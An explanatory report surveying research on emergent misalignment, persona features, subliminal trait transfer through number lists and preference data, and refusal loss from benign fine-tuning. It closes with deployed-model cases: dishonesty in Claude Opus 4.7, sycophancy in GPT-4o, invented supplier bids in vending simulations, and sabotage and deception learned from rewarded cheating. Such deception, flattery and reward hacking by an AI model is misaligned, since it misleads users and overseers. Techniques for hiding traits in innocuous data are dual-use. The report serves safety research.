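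A further test used a version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B that had no chat or safety training. It answered every question with code, so the researchers placed the questions inside a small web program. After training on insecure code, it gave misaligned answers more often than the chat-trained version did. This is evidence that the effect doesn't depend on earlier safety training, although some answers were hard to classify. For example, a script that displays the message "join my cult" is both insecure code and a strange thing to tell a user.

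### Bad advice works better than bad code

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad advice made it more broadly misaligned than fine-tuning it on insecure code did. They had GPT-4o write about 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Every set of wrong answers produced this result, and the subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than the obviously wrong ones.

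Insecure code affects other models much less reliably. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the GPT-4o result, then trained 12 open models on both secure and insecure code, with two random seeds each. Insecure code made only two models significantly more misaligned than secure code did with both seeds, and three more with one seed. The models were tested on completing 240 unfinished sentences, including one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. The DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code would "end the friendship", while the version trained on insecure code threatened murder. All 12 models became more misaligned when trained on reckless medical advice instead, though advice that endangers patients is much closer than insecure code to the test's questions about harm.

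Domingues and colleagues found that eight open models trained on insecure code had an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on the original eight questions. But the models' discriminatory answers rose by 0.18, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 the largest possible increase. Two fine-tuned models with the same rate on the eight questions could misbehave in different ways. In 68% of such pairs, the change in at least one of eight behaviors, such as deception or flattery, differed by more than 0.20.

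Larger models may be more susceptible. Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67 between model size and effect strength, driven by models with more than 200 billion weights. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship, but they tested no model with more than 70 billion weights. Their most susceptible model had only 14 billion. A Qwen3.8 model with 27 billion weights barely changed on any of 13 datasets. They suggest that its unusual architecture limits the effect of LoRA, which adjusted the attention weights in only 16 of its 64 layers.

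### Strengthening a persona the model already knows

A model trained on web text has to predict the words of many kinds of people, including villains and internet trolls. If it represents such characters internally, fine-tuning could reduce the loss on bad advice by making one of them more active. That character would then affect the model's answers to unrelated questions, such as those about boredom or marriage.

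Wang and colleagues looked for such characters with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. They trained one with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations for pretraining text, then searched in four steps:

1. Run the model on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning on bad data, and record each feature's average activation.
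2. Keep the 1,000 features whose activation rose the most.
3. Add each feature's direction to the original model's activations to see whether the answers become misaligned, and subtract it in fine-tuned models to see whether they improve.
4. Interpret the strongest features by reading the texts that activate them most.

Wang and colleagues call the strongest of their final ten features the "toxic persona" feature. It responds mostly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Amplifying it in the original GPT-4o caused misaligned answers, and suppressing it in fine-tuned models reduced them. The change in its activation separated every misaligned model in the comparison from every aligned one. Several of the other features relate to sarcasm.

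Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. The model became broadly misaligned, even though a reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written example of bad advice. This further suggests that training drew on something already in the model. In its written reasoning, a version without safety training sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona.

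Fine-tuning also weakens the model's usual character. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) found that training on bad advice reduced one feature's activation more than any other's. That feature is normally most active at the start of an assistant's reply. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models without making them incoherent. Many features of this kind could correct a misaligned model, but suppressing them in the original model did little to make it misaligned. Losing the helpful character therefore probably isn't enough to explain the harmful answers.

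The toxic persona feature can become more active before the model visibly misbehaves. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect examples, the feature's activation rose substantially with 5% incorrect data, about 300 of 6,000 examples. Misaligned answers first appeared at 25% incorrect data for health advice and 75% for code.

### How to extract a persona vector

Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, test the same idea without a sparse autoencoder. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes how to obtain one automatically from a written description of a trait. A model answers the same questions under instructions to display the trait and under instructions to do the opposite. The vector is the difference between its average activations at one layer:

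persona vector = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

The dot product of this vector with the change in average activation after fine-tuning measures how far training has moved the model toward the trait. Researchers can also steer the model with the vector to strengthen or weaken the trait. Betley and colleagues cite such interventions, during and after training, as evidence that shared features drive emergent misalignment.

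*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that the same trait has a different vector depending on which persona the model has adopted. Measurements that use a vector from the ordinary assistant may therefore become less accurate when fine-tuning changes the persona.

### Tracing persona features to web text

If personas come from pretraining, researchers should be able to find the kind of text behind them. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned four open models with 7 to 27 billion weights on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice. After fine-tuning, between 17% and 35% of the models' answers were misaligned. They repeated the sparse-autoencoder analysis and found features for sarcasm, manipulation and attempts to remove an assistant's restrictions. Amplifying one feature in Gemma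 3 27B made 62% of its answers misaligned, more than fine-tuning had. Amplifying random features from the same pool almost never had this effect.

Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for those that activated the features most strongly. Many were about fictional villains, domination or abuse, while mocking texts on all sorts of subjects activated the sarcasm features. The documents came from an open collection similar to the models' pretraining data, which is not public. A document can also activate a feature without having helped create it.

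To test the connection, the researchers fine-tuned models on these documents, paired with questions that the documents could answer. In the run with the most misalignment, 4.6% of answers were misaligned and 32% were incoherent. The researchers also had another model write new questions and answers inspired by the documents. Training on 1,000 of these synthetic pairs made 10.4% of Gemma 3's answers misaligned, with less than 10% incoherent. With synthetic pairs inspired by random documents, 4.0% were misaligned, so both the subject of the documents and the form of the training examples mattered.

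In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) did get broad misalignment from human writing, by training models on answers from an online chemistry forum. The forum posts may have worked better than web documents because they are already answers to questions. The lowest-voted answers caused more misalignment than the highest-voted ones, but even the highest-voted ones caused some, so bad content can't be the whole explanation for this result. The model may also have forgotten part of its earlier safety training.

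### Why a broad change may be easier to learn

The persona account describes what changes inside the model, but it doesn't explain why the model fails to learn the narrower rule of giving bad advice only about medicine. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can learn the narrow rule when the training loss includes a KL-divergence penalty, which discourages changes in the model's other output.

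They then found that the broad solution was more efficient than the narrow one, with a lower training loss, and more stable, because disturbing it did less damage to its performance. The direction for general misalignment also had more influence on the model's predictions for pretraining text, which suggests that it was already more important to the model before fine-tuning.

Suppose a model has two weights that affect its score for a harmful answer. One raises the score on all prompts, and the other raises it only on medical prompts. The score starts at −4 for every prompt, which gives a harmful answer a probability of about 2%. If every training example is medical, both weights receive the same gradient and grow by the same amount.

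| General weight | Medical weight | Harmful answers to medical prompts (%) | Harmful answers to other prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 50 | 12 |
| 3 | 3 | 88 | 27 |
| 4 | 4 | 98 | 50 |
| 5 | 5 | 99.8 | 73 |

The narrow solution would leave the general weight at 0 and raise the medical weight to 8. It gives the same 98% on medical prompts, but the total change in the weights has a length of 8, compared with √(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7 for the broad solution. Nothing in the training data favors the narrow solution, but a penalty for changing the answers to other prompts would, as would adding harmless examples on other subjects.

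The table also shows how misalignment can appear late even if its cause grows from the first step. When the model has almost finished learning the medical task, much of the general weight's visible effect is still to come. Schreiber and Goldstein observed a similar delay in open models trained on insecure code. On average, the models had learned 93% of the task before their misalignment became statistically significant, so stopping early could often prevent it. With medical advice, misalignment appeared much earlier, after the models had learned about 39% of the task.

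Betley and colleagues also found that a Qwen model began to learn insecure coding before its misalignment was measurable, but they doubted that stopping training early would be a simple solution. The delay doesn't seem to be a case of grokking. The supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* reports that removing weight decay, a change that makes grokking less likely, had no effect on misalignment. When training continued past one pass through the data, misalignment plateaued instead of jumping late.

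Zhang and colleagues examined the link with training loss directly. In most of their experiments, misalignment rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the reduction in loss. The two-weight model behaves in a similar way. When its training loss is small, the score for a harmful answer to other prompts is approximately

score on other prompts ≈ −2 − ½ × log(training loss)

so each tenfold fall in loss raises this score by about 1.15.

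Zhang and colleagues also tried to find a narrower solution by varying how the learning rate rose and fell during training on risky financial advice. No learning-rate schedule clearly improved the model's answers to general questions at a similar or lower training loss. This fits the idea that training reaches the broad solution by default. But the experiments used only one model and one dataset, and Soligo and colleagues' penalty shows that other solutions exist.

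### Similarity to the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the spread of misalignment is ordinary generalization, and that the original model's activations can predict where it will appear. They took 822 prompts from real chatbot conversations, all of which a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. For each one, they measured the distance between its activation and the average activation of the training prompts:

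distance = 1 − cosine similarity

They then fine-tuned the model and had a judge score its answers for harm. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.73, where −1 means that greater distance always went with less harm. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07, so distance had little relation to harm at that point.

The correlation of −0.73 is probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers averaged harm scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the variation between individual prompts, and reported the layer with the strongest correlation. For the three advice datasets, the closer prompts were also more open-ended and gave the model more freedom to say something harmful. This could help explain the correlation for those datasets, but not for insecure code, where distance had no such link with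 open-endedness.

Li and colleagues next changed the format of the training data but kept its content. They turned medical advice into requests for a program that returns the advice, and insecure code into conversations about how to write a program. The same content caused more misalignment as advice than as code. Changing the format lowered the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average, which would turn a rate of 40% into 19%.

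Different datasets can move a model toward misalignment in different directions. In an Olmo model with 32 billion weights, the misalignment directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77. The directions from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04, so they were almost perpendicular. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised the rate to 15.3%.

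Distance predicts harm scores less well when the wording changes only slightly. When the researchers added random tokens to the end of the original eight questions, the scores varied widely, but distance barely predicted these differences. A direction fitted to the fine-tuned model's scores on other prompts did much better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75. That method needs results from the fine-tuned model, so it can explain the pattern only after training.

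### Does misalignment disappear as easily as it appears?

If fine-tuning only makes a persona more active, a little good data might reverse the change. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it again on secure code. About 120 examples reduced its misalignment to 0.1%. Fine-tuning it instead on correct health advice, a different subject, reduced misalignment to 0.5% in a similar number of steps.

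Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, at first found the same thing in a 14-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model. They trained it on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. Misalignment fell sharply after only 40 safe examples, and the second round of risky advice didn't bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and risky advice could make the model misaligned again.

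These experiments weaken the argument that a quick recovery shows a persona switching on and off, but they don't overturn the GPT-4o result, because they used one model and mainly one dataset. The model may have learned something from the length of the answers as well as their content. Rao and colleagues also looked for an abrupt change of direction in the LoRA weights, which earlier work had linked to the start of misalignment, and found no consistent connection.

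### Testing the explanations against each other

Domingues and colleagues note that researchers have tested each explanation on different data, models and training methods, so the explanations are hard to compare directly. Existing results still support some versions of the explanations more than others.

| Result | Existing persona | Easier broad solution | Similarity to training data |
|---|---|---|---|
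| Secure code has no such effect, even with the same prompts | Explains it | Explains it | Explains it only if the responses count too |
| Amplifying one feature causes misalignment | Explains it | Compatible | Does not predict it |
| Models can learn narrow misalignment, but only with a penalty | Does not predict it | Explains it | Compatible |
| Questions in the training format get worse answers | Explains it only if the persona depends on context | Does not predict it | Explains it |
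| Advice and code move a model in different directions | Explains it only with several personas | Conflicts with a single broad solution | Explains it |

The first row shows that the similarity explanation is incomplete. The secure and insecure code datasets contain the same 6,000 requests, so a distance based only on prompts is identical for both. That distance can indicate where a new behavior will appear, but predicting which behavior it will be also requires considering what the model learned from the responses.

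The format results conflict with the idea that the model adopts one evil character in every situation. Li and colleagues tested this idea by instructing the original models to be evil. With that instruction, the correlation between distance and harm averaged only −0.08, but it ranged from −0.66 to +0.69 across models. After fine-tuning on insecure code, the average was −0.75. Fine-tuning therefore has a more local effect than an instruction that applies to every prompt. The result doesn't rule out a persona that becomes more active on prompts close to the training data.

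In that weaker form, the three explanations are compatible. In the two-weight model, the general weight represents a persona. It grows because that is the shortest route to a low loss, and its effect on a prompt depends on how strongly the prompt activates it. If a prompt activates the general weight half as much, the probability of a harmful answer at the 98% stage is 12% instead of 50%.

The explanations conflict over whether all bad data leads to the same kind of misalignment. Soligo and colleagues report that models fine-tuned on different datasets converge on a single direction. Li and colleagues also found high similarity, but only among datasets in the form of advice or ordinary conversation. Wang and colleagues' results also point to more than one persona. Their insecure-code models were more likely to express a desire for control, while their bad-advice models more often gave users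 harmful recommendations. A single shared direction may describe the effect of bad advice well without describing the effect of bad data in general.

Mixing harmless data into the training set provides another test. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models trained on both insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of ordinary questions. But when the system prompt shared some elements with the coding data, misaligned answers returned, becoming more common as the share of insecure code grew. The similarity explanation predicts this, because the helpful conversations resemble the ordinary questions and the insecure code resembles the coding prompt. The easier-solution argument can also account for it, because a purely broad change would raise the loss on the helpful conversations. The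 persona explanation can account for it only if the model learns when to adopt the persona.

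## Can harmless-looking examples have side effects?

Training examples can have side effects even when nothing in them looks wrong. An outdated bird name is a cue about when a text was written, and a list of numbers can carry a statistical trace of the model that produced it. Thousands of ordinary preference pairs can each slightly favor the same trait, and helpful answers can share a format that makes a model trained on them less likely to refuse. In all four cases, the evidence comes from whole datasets rather than single examples.

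### Old names for birds

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained models to use outdated names for birds. The models then answered unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century. For example, they called the telegraph a recent invention. Ye and colleagues count six datasets in that work with surprising side effects, including one that uses city names. The side effects include personas from other eras and a pro-Israel slant.

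A reviewer looking for false or harmful content would not flag the bird names, but they occur mostly in old texts. Suppose one document in 10,000 is from the nineteenth century, and an old bird name is 100 times as likely to appear in one of those as in a modern document. One such name raises the odds that a document is old from about 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100. If the names are independent clues, a second makes the odds even, and a third makes them 100 to 1. A model has to use cues like these to predict text well.

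Fine-tuning could use the same link. One change that makes the model write like a nineteenth-century author lowers the loss on every old name at once, whereas memorizing the names takes a separate change for each. This is the argument that a broad solution is easier to learn, applied to data without harmful content. The argument fits the result, but the result alone doesn't prove it. The practical risk is smaller than the example suggests, because an auditor would immediately flag a list of bird names as unlike ordinary training data, as Ye and colleagues point out.

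### Preferences that pass through numbers

Numbers give a human reader even less to go on. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported subliminal learning, in which a trait passes from one model to another through training data that does not mention the trait. Their basic experiment has four steps:

1. Instruct a model, the teacher, to love owls, and have it continue lists of numbers.
2. Discard every response that contains anything except numbers.
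3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists, without the instruction about owls.
4. Ask the student for its favorite animal.

The student names owls more often than before. Misaligned behavior can pass between models in the same way.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with 10,000 lists per dataset and a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model. When the teacher's favorite was wolves, the share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%, depending on the size of the LoRA matrices. With dolphins, there was no effect at any size. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often become more likely to name traits related to the teacher's, which a test for the teacher's own trait would miss.

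The prompt at test time mattered as much as the choice of animal. When Nief and colleagues put a standard instruction naming ChatGPT before every training example, the student mentioned wolves in up to 97.9% of its answers under that instruction. Under Qwen's default instruction, the same student mentioned them in 0.9% of its answers. A developer who tests a model under a different instruction from the one in the training data could miss the side effect.

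### Why the student moves toward the teacher

Cloud and colleagues explain the effect with a result about a single training step. Suppose teacher and student start from the same weights and the trait has changed the teacher's weights by a small amount δ. Take any text and any one of the model's output scores for it, and let J list how much that score changes with each weight. The teacher's score then differs from the student's by about J · δ. A gradient step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights in proportion to

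Δ = η × (J · δ) × J

and the part of this change that points toward the teacher is

Δ · δ = η × (J · δ)²

A square can't be negative, so the step never takes the student away from the teacher, whatever the text is about.

Suppose the model has two weights and the trait has raised the teacher's first weight by 1, so δ = (1, 0). With a learning rate of 1, two unrelated texts give these steps:

| Text | J | Difference in scores | Change in the student's weights |
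|---|---|---|---|
| First | (0.1, 0.3) | 0.1 | (0.01, 0.03) |
| Second | (0.1, −0.3) | 0.1 | (0.01, −0.03) |
| Both | | | (0.02, 0) |

Each text mainly moves the second weight, which has nothing to do with the trait. Those movements cancel, while the small movements toward the teacher add up. The need for this canceling may partly explain why demonstrations usually take tens of thousands of examples, a figure from *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026).

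If the student starts from different weights, its sensitivities J′ replace J in the step. The movement toward the teacher then depends on (J · δ) × (J′ · δ), which can be negative. The two models' scores also differ for reasons unrelated to the trait.

The proof covers only the first step, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that later steps need not stay aligned with the teacher. Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested whether later steps stay aligned in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. They used a small network for recognizing handwritten digits, with ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognize digits using the ten digit outputs. The student started from the same initial weights and learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise.

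The student nevertheless recognized 55% of real digits on average across 100 runs, where guessing would give about 10%. The gradients for matching the extra outputs and for recognizing digits had an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, but the similarity was positive in 78% of steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed the shared part of the gradient at every step, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student matched the extra outputs just as well. This is strong evidence that a weak but persistent overlap between the gradients causes the transfer, at least in a small network.

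### When teacher and student differ

Cloud and colleagues found that a dataset from GPT-4.1 nano passed on traits to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not to Qwen2.5, according to Stanford's *Subliminal Effects* (2026). *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that traits can pass between different models, though much more weakly. The experiments used small Pythia and OLMo models trained only on general text, and varied whether teacher and student shared the same initial random weights, the order of the pretraining data, or the data itself.

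A run counts as a clear effect in the table if the student gave the target animal a higher probability than every control student did. The control students were trained on numbers from a model without the preference.

| Teacher and student | Runs with a clear effect (%) | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47 | 6.0 |
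| Pythia, different initial weights and data order | 19 | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86 | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different initial weights and data | 37 | 2.5 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14 | 2.5 |

All these shares are well above chance. However, the medians exclude runs without a clear effect, and Pythia's strongest results between different models often required training the student for so long that it became worse at predicting ordinary text.

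Testing the data on a copy of the teacher isn't a reliable safety check either. Tang and colleagues compared versions of the same model saved at different points in pretraining and found that some were good at passing on a preference but poor at acquiring one. Data from such a model may have little effect on a copy of that model but still affect a different one.

How the numbers carry the effect seems to vary between models. Tang and colleagues replaced each number in the lists with a random one, preserving only how often the teacher started its lists with each number. These artificial lists retained 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. So in Pythia, much of the effect comes from some numbers being more common than others. In larger chat models, shuffling the numbers had removed most of the effect. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) explains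 this by treating the teacher as essentially a random network when it writes the data, so that only a student with the same starting weights could trace the pattern back. But weak transfer does occur between different models, which counts against the strict version of that claim.

Researchers also disagree about whether the effect depends on the training method. Nief and colleagues saw it disappear when they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA. But Tang and colleagues saw it when they trained all the weights of a Pythia model with 160 million weights, using plain gradient descent. The effect therefore doesn't require LoRA in general, though LoRA may matter more in larger chat models.

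### Coding skill in single words

A teacher's answers can also pass on some of its skill. In *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) trained a copy of a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model to write better code. They then asked this teacher to choose between two ordinary words in prompts unrelated to programming. In one prompt, the teacher chose between "jacket" and "tie" as the next word in a list that included "stockings" and "blouse".

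The original model was almost exactly undecided in every prompt, giving "tie" a probability of 50.4% in this one. To a first approximation,

teacher's preference ≈ original preference + effect of the coding update

so when the original preference is close to zero, even a tiny effect can decide which word the teacher picks. Each answer reveals the direction of the effect but not its size.

Zhang and colleagues then trained a fresh copy of the original model on 5,664 of these prompts, each paired with the teacher's one-word answer. It scored 51.2% on HumanEval+, a programming test, which matched the teacher's score and was up from 43.3% before training. A control model, trained on the same answers paired with the wrong prompts, scored 45.9%. The difference of 5.3 points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 9.6) is about nine of the test's 164 problems. They repeated the experiment with five new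 teachers and sets of prompts, three times each, and the model trained on correctly paired answers outscored the control in all 15 comparisons.

Ordinary data is unlikely to transfer this much. Without the restriction to near-ties, the student scored 4.3 points lower for the same number of questions to the teacher. In three other models, the average gain was positive but could have been due to chance. The method also didn't transfer everything the teacher had learned. A teacher that had memorized the test's solutions scored 39 points higher than before, but its student didn't improve, and neither did the student of a teacher that had learned a secret code. The word choices probably brought out ability that the original model already had, much as training on a single mathematics problem does.

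### How small leans add up

Data doesn't have to come from a teacher with the trait. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, argue that almost any example leans slightly toward or away from almost any trait. Their measure compares the probability of a response with and without an instruction to show the trait:

lean of a response = log p(response | prompt, instruction) − log p(response | prompt)

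The lean of a preference pair is the lean of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one.

The theory relies on a regularity in language models, which is that the log-probability of a response is approximately the dot product of two vectors with about 10,000 numbers each, one for the instruction and one for the prompt and response. An instruction to love owls therefore corresponds to a direction, and an example's lean is its component in that direction. Fine-tuning moves the model roughly along the sum of the examples' vectors. If their leans add up to a large positive number, the model starts to behave as if it had received the instruction. According to *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Syla and Li, 2026), the theory also assumes that the examples' vectors barely change during fine-tuning and are similar in different models.

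Suppose a model mentions owls in 1.8% of its answers (a log-odds of −4), and each preference pair moves the log-odds up or down by 0.0005. One pair then changes the rate by less than 0.001 percentage points.

| Training data | Total change in log-odds | Answers that mention owls (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 random pairs | typically ±0.05 | 1.7 to 1.9 |
| 10,000 pairs that all lean toward owls | +5 | 73 |
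| 100,000 pairs, 52.5% of which lean toward owls | +2.5 | 18 |

In the last row, 52,500 pairs push one way and 47,500 the other, leaving a net push of 5,000 pairs. Chance alone would typically leave about 300, so an imbalance this large needs a systematic cause, such as a shared source. This calculation assumes that every pair keeps its full effect, although real effects shrink as the model learns.

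This account covers subliminal learning as a special case. If the teacher writes its responses under the instruction, their average lean is the KL divergence between its output distributions with and without the instruction, which can't be negative. So the lists of numbers lean toward owls on average, even though no list mentions owls.

To test the theory, Aden-Ali and colleagues used an ordinary preference dataset for training helpful assistants. They scored its pairs with a 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 model, removed pairs directly related to the trait, and trained on the tenth that leaned most strongly toward the trait. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them* (Shetty, 2026) gives an example in which a model trained toward elephants answers a question about personal budgeting with a warning about "the elephant in the bushes". Other selections made models reply in a language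 absent from the training data or take on the persona of an evil ruler. The effects also appeared in models with different architectures.

In a separate test in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), pairs selected this way made every student model more flattering or more misaligned than randomly chosen pairs did. These experiments show that an ordinary dataset contains enough examples that lean slightly toward a trait to produce it. Because the researchers picked the pairs deliberately, the results don't show how often an unselected dataset would produce a trait by accident.

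### The same idea inside the model

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) also explains subliminal learning as movement in one direction, but in the model's activations. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations by a roughly constant vector. Training on the numbers the teacher generates then gives the student a similar shift, so it behaves as if someone were adding the vector to its activations.

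Blank and colleagues tested this in both the teacher and the student. When they removed the vector from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the effect reached the student. When they undid the student's own shift after training, its preference fell by more than half. The vector therefore explains much but not all of the effect.

The account also predicts which traits the student will learn. Across 16 animals, the strength of the preference produced by adding a vector directly to Qwen's activations had a correlation of 0.75 with the strength of the preference the student learned. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the vector produced no preference, and the student learned none. Students also learned random vectors, but their behavior did not recognizably change.

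The two accounts differ most clearly over transfer between models. A vector in one model's activations has effects specific to that model, and Blank and colleagues argue that only these remain when the data contains only numbers, which would explain why the effect rarely transfers to a different model. Aden-Ali and colleagues assume that different models represent prompts and responses similarly, which explains why their preference pairs do affect other models. Both could be right, because preference pairs are ordinary text whose meaning different models share. But number preferences transfer weakly between Pythia and OLMo, which suggests that the effects of number data aren't entirely specific to one model.

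### Losing refusals by accident

The best-known side effect of fine-tuning on harmless data is that the model refuses fewer harmful requests. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues found that fine-tuning on common, benign instruction datasets could weaken a model's safety training, though less than fine-tuning on harmful examples did. In *What Is in Your Safe Data?* (2024), He, Xia and Henderson found that some harmless examples, many of them formatted as lists or mathematics questions, weakened refusals much more than others.

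Shared gradients are a likely explanation. Almost every response in ordinary instruction data begins by helping, so training on it can make a helpful opening more probable for all prompts, including harmful ones. If this lowered the log-odds of refusing by 2 for every prompt, the refusal rate for a blatantly harmful request might fall from 98% (a log-odds of 4) to 88%, while the rate for a less obviously harmful one might fall from 73% to 27%. A test that contains only blatantly harmful requests could therefore miss most of the change.

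Models can probably lose refusals in other ways too. The preference training described earlier also made models refuse less, even though most of its pairs consisted of two refusals and so didn't teach the models to begin by helping.

The insecure-code experiments showed that a loss of refusals and broader misalignment can occur separately, so developers who fine-tune on harmless data need to test for both.

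## Has this happened in the training of deployed models?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both linked unwanted behavior in released models to training meant to teach something else. Usually, the developer either inferred the cause or removed it while making other changes. The only controlled tests come from Tülu 3, an open model, and from an experiment Anthropic set up for the purpose.

| Unwanted behavior | Suspected cause | Test of the cause |
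|---|---|---|
| Dishonesty in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 | Training on business skills and on resisting hostile agents | Partial: the next model left this training out but also differed in other ways |
| Flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o | A reward based on user ratings, combined with other changes | Partial: OpenAI withdrew the whole update |
| Talk of goblins in OpenAI's GPT-5 models | A reward for a playful personality | None reported: OpenAI removed the reward but gave no results for a retrained model |
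| Rejection of true sums in two Claude models | Unknown | None: the training data is private |
| Rejection of true statements about inventors in Tülu 3 | About 250 examples that reject false ones | Retraining with different amounts of this data |
| Sabotage and deception in an experimental Anthropic model | Rewards for cheating on coding tasks | Training in which the model could not learn to cheat |

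### Business training and dishonesty in Claude

Some of Claude Opus 4.7's training focused on business skills and on robustness against adversarial agents, according to the *System Card* (2026), or test report, that Anthropic published with the next model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that this training "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty" and removed it for Opus 4.8.

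The difference showed in Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by Andon Labs in which a model runs a vending machine business for a year. The model starts with $500, finds suppliers, negotiates with them by email and sets prices. Opus 4.8 did not misbehave as Opus 4.7 had, but it fell for scams more easily and negotiated worse deals. The table shows final balances at two effort settings, which control how much the model reasons.

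| Model | High effort | Max effort |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | $7,971 | $10,937 |
| Opus 4.8 | $5,787 | $2,992 |

The missing training probably doesn't explain the whole gap at Max effort. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens at that setting as Opus 4.7. It therefore reached its context limit more often and had to condense its record of earlier events, which may have made it lose useful details. Opus 4.8 at High effort is probably the fairer comparison, because it used about as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7 did at Max. It still ended with about half as much money.

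This is weaker evidence than a controlled test, because Opus 4.8 differed from Opus 4.7 in other ways. For example, it was ten times less prone to overconfidence in one of Anthropic's tests, and the missing business training may have had little to do with that. Anthropic's short account doesn't explain how the company discovered the link.

Removing the training may also have made the model more vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page. Without additional safeguards, the attack success rate rose from 2.3% for Opus 4.7 to 7.0% for Opus 4.8 in coding tasks, and from 0.5% to 7.1% when the model operated a computer. It fell from 40.0% to 31.5% in web browsing, but testers had developed those attacks against Opus 4.7. Less practice with hostile agents could explain the two increases, although Anthropic's explanation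 covers only the vending simulation.

Resistance to these attacks later recovered. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports attack success rates of 0.56% in coding and 0.54% in computer use. It also describes Opus 5 as Anthropic's most aligned model so far on an automated behavioral audit.

Dishonest dealing returned in the vending simulation, however. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5, another later model, falsely told a supplier that a competitor had quoted a lower price. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 set a record on the test while inventing supplier bids and breaking truces. It may be hard to train a model to negotiate well without also training it to deceive. But deception can also be profitable in the simulation itself, and these results don't show whether Anthropic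 had reintroduced any business training.

### User ratings and flattery in GPT-4o

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, as well as flattering users, an updated version of GPT-4o validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several weighted reward signals. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. User ratings sometimes favor agreeable answers, so they probably made the problem worse. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said only that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

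Changing the weights can reverse which answer wins. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer one point above a flattering one, and user ratings put the flattering answer two points ahead. The frank answer's overall lead is then

lead = main weight × 1 − ratings weight × 2

| Main weight | Ratings weight | Lead of the frank answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | +0.7 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | +0.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.2 |

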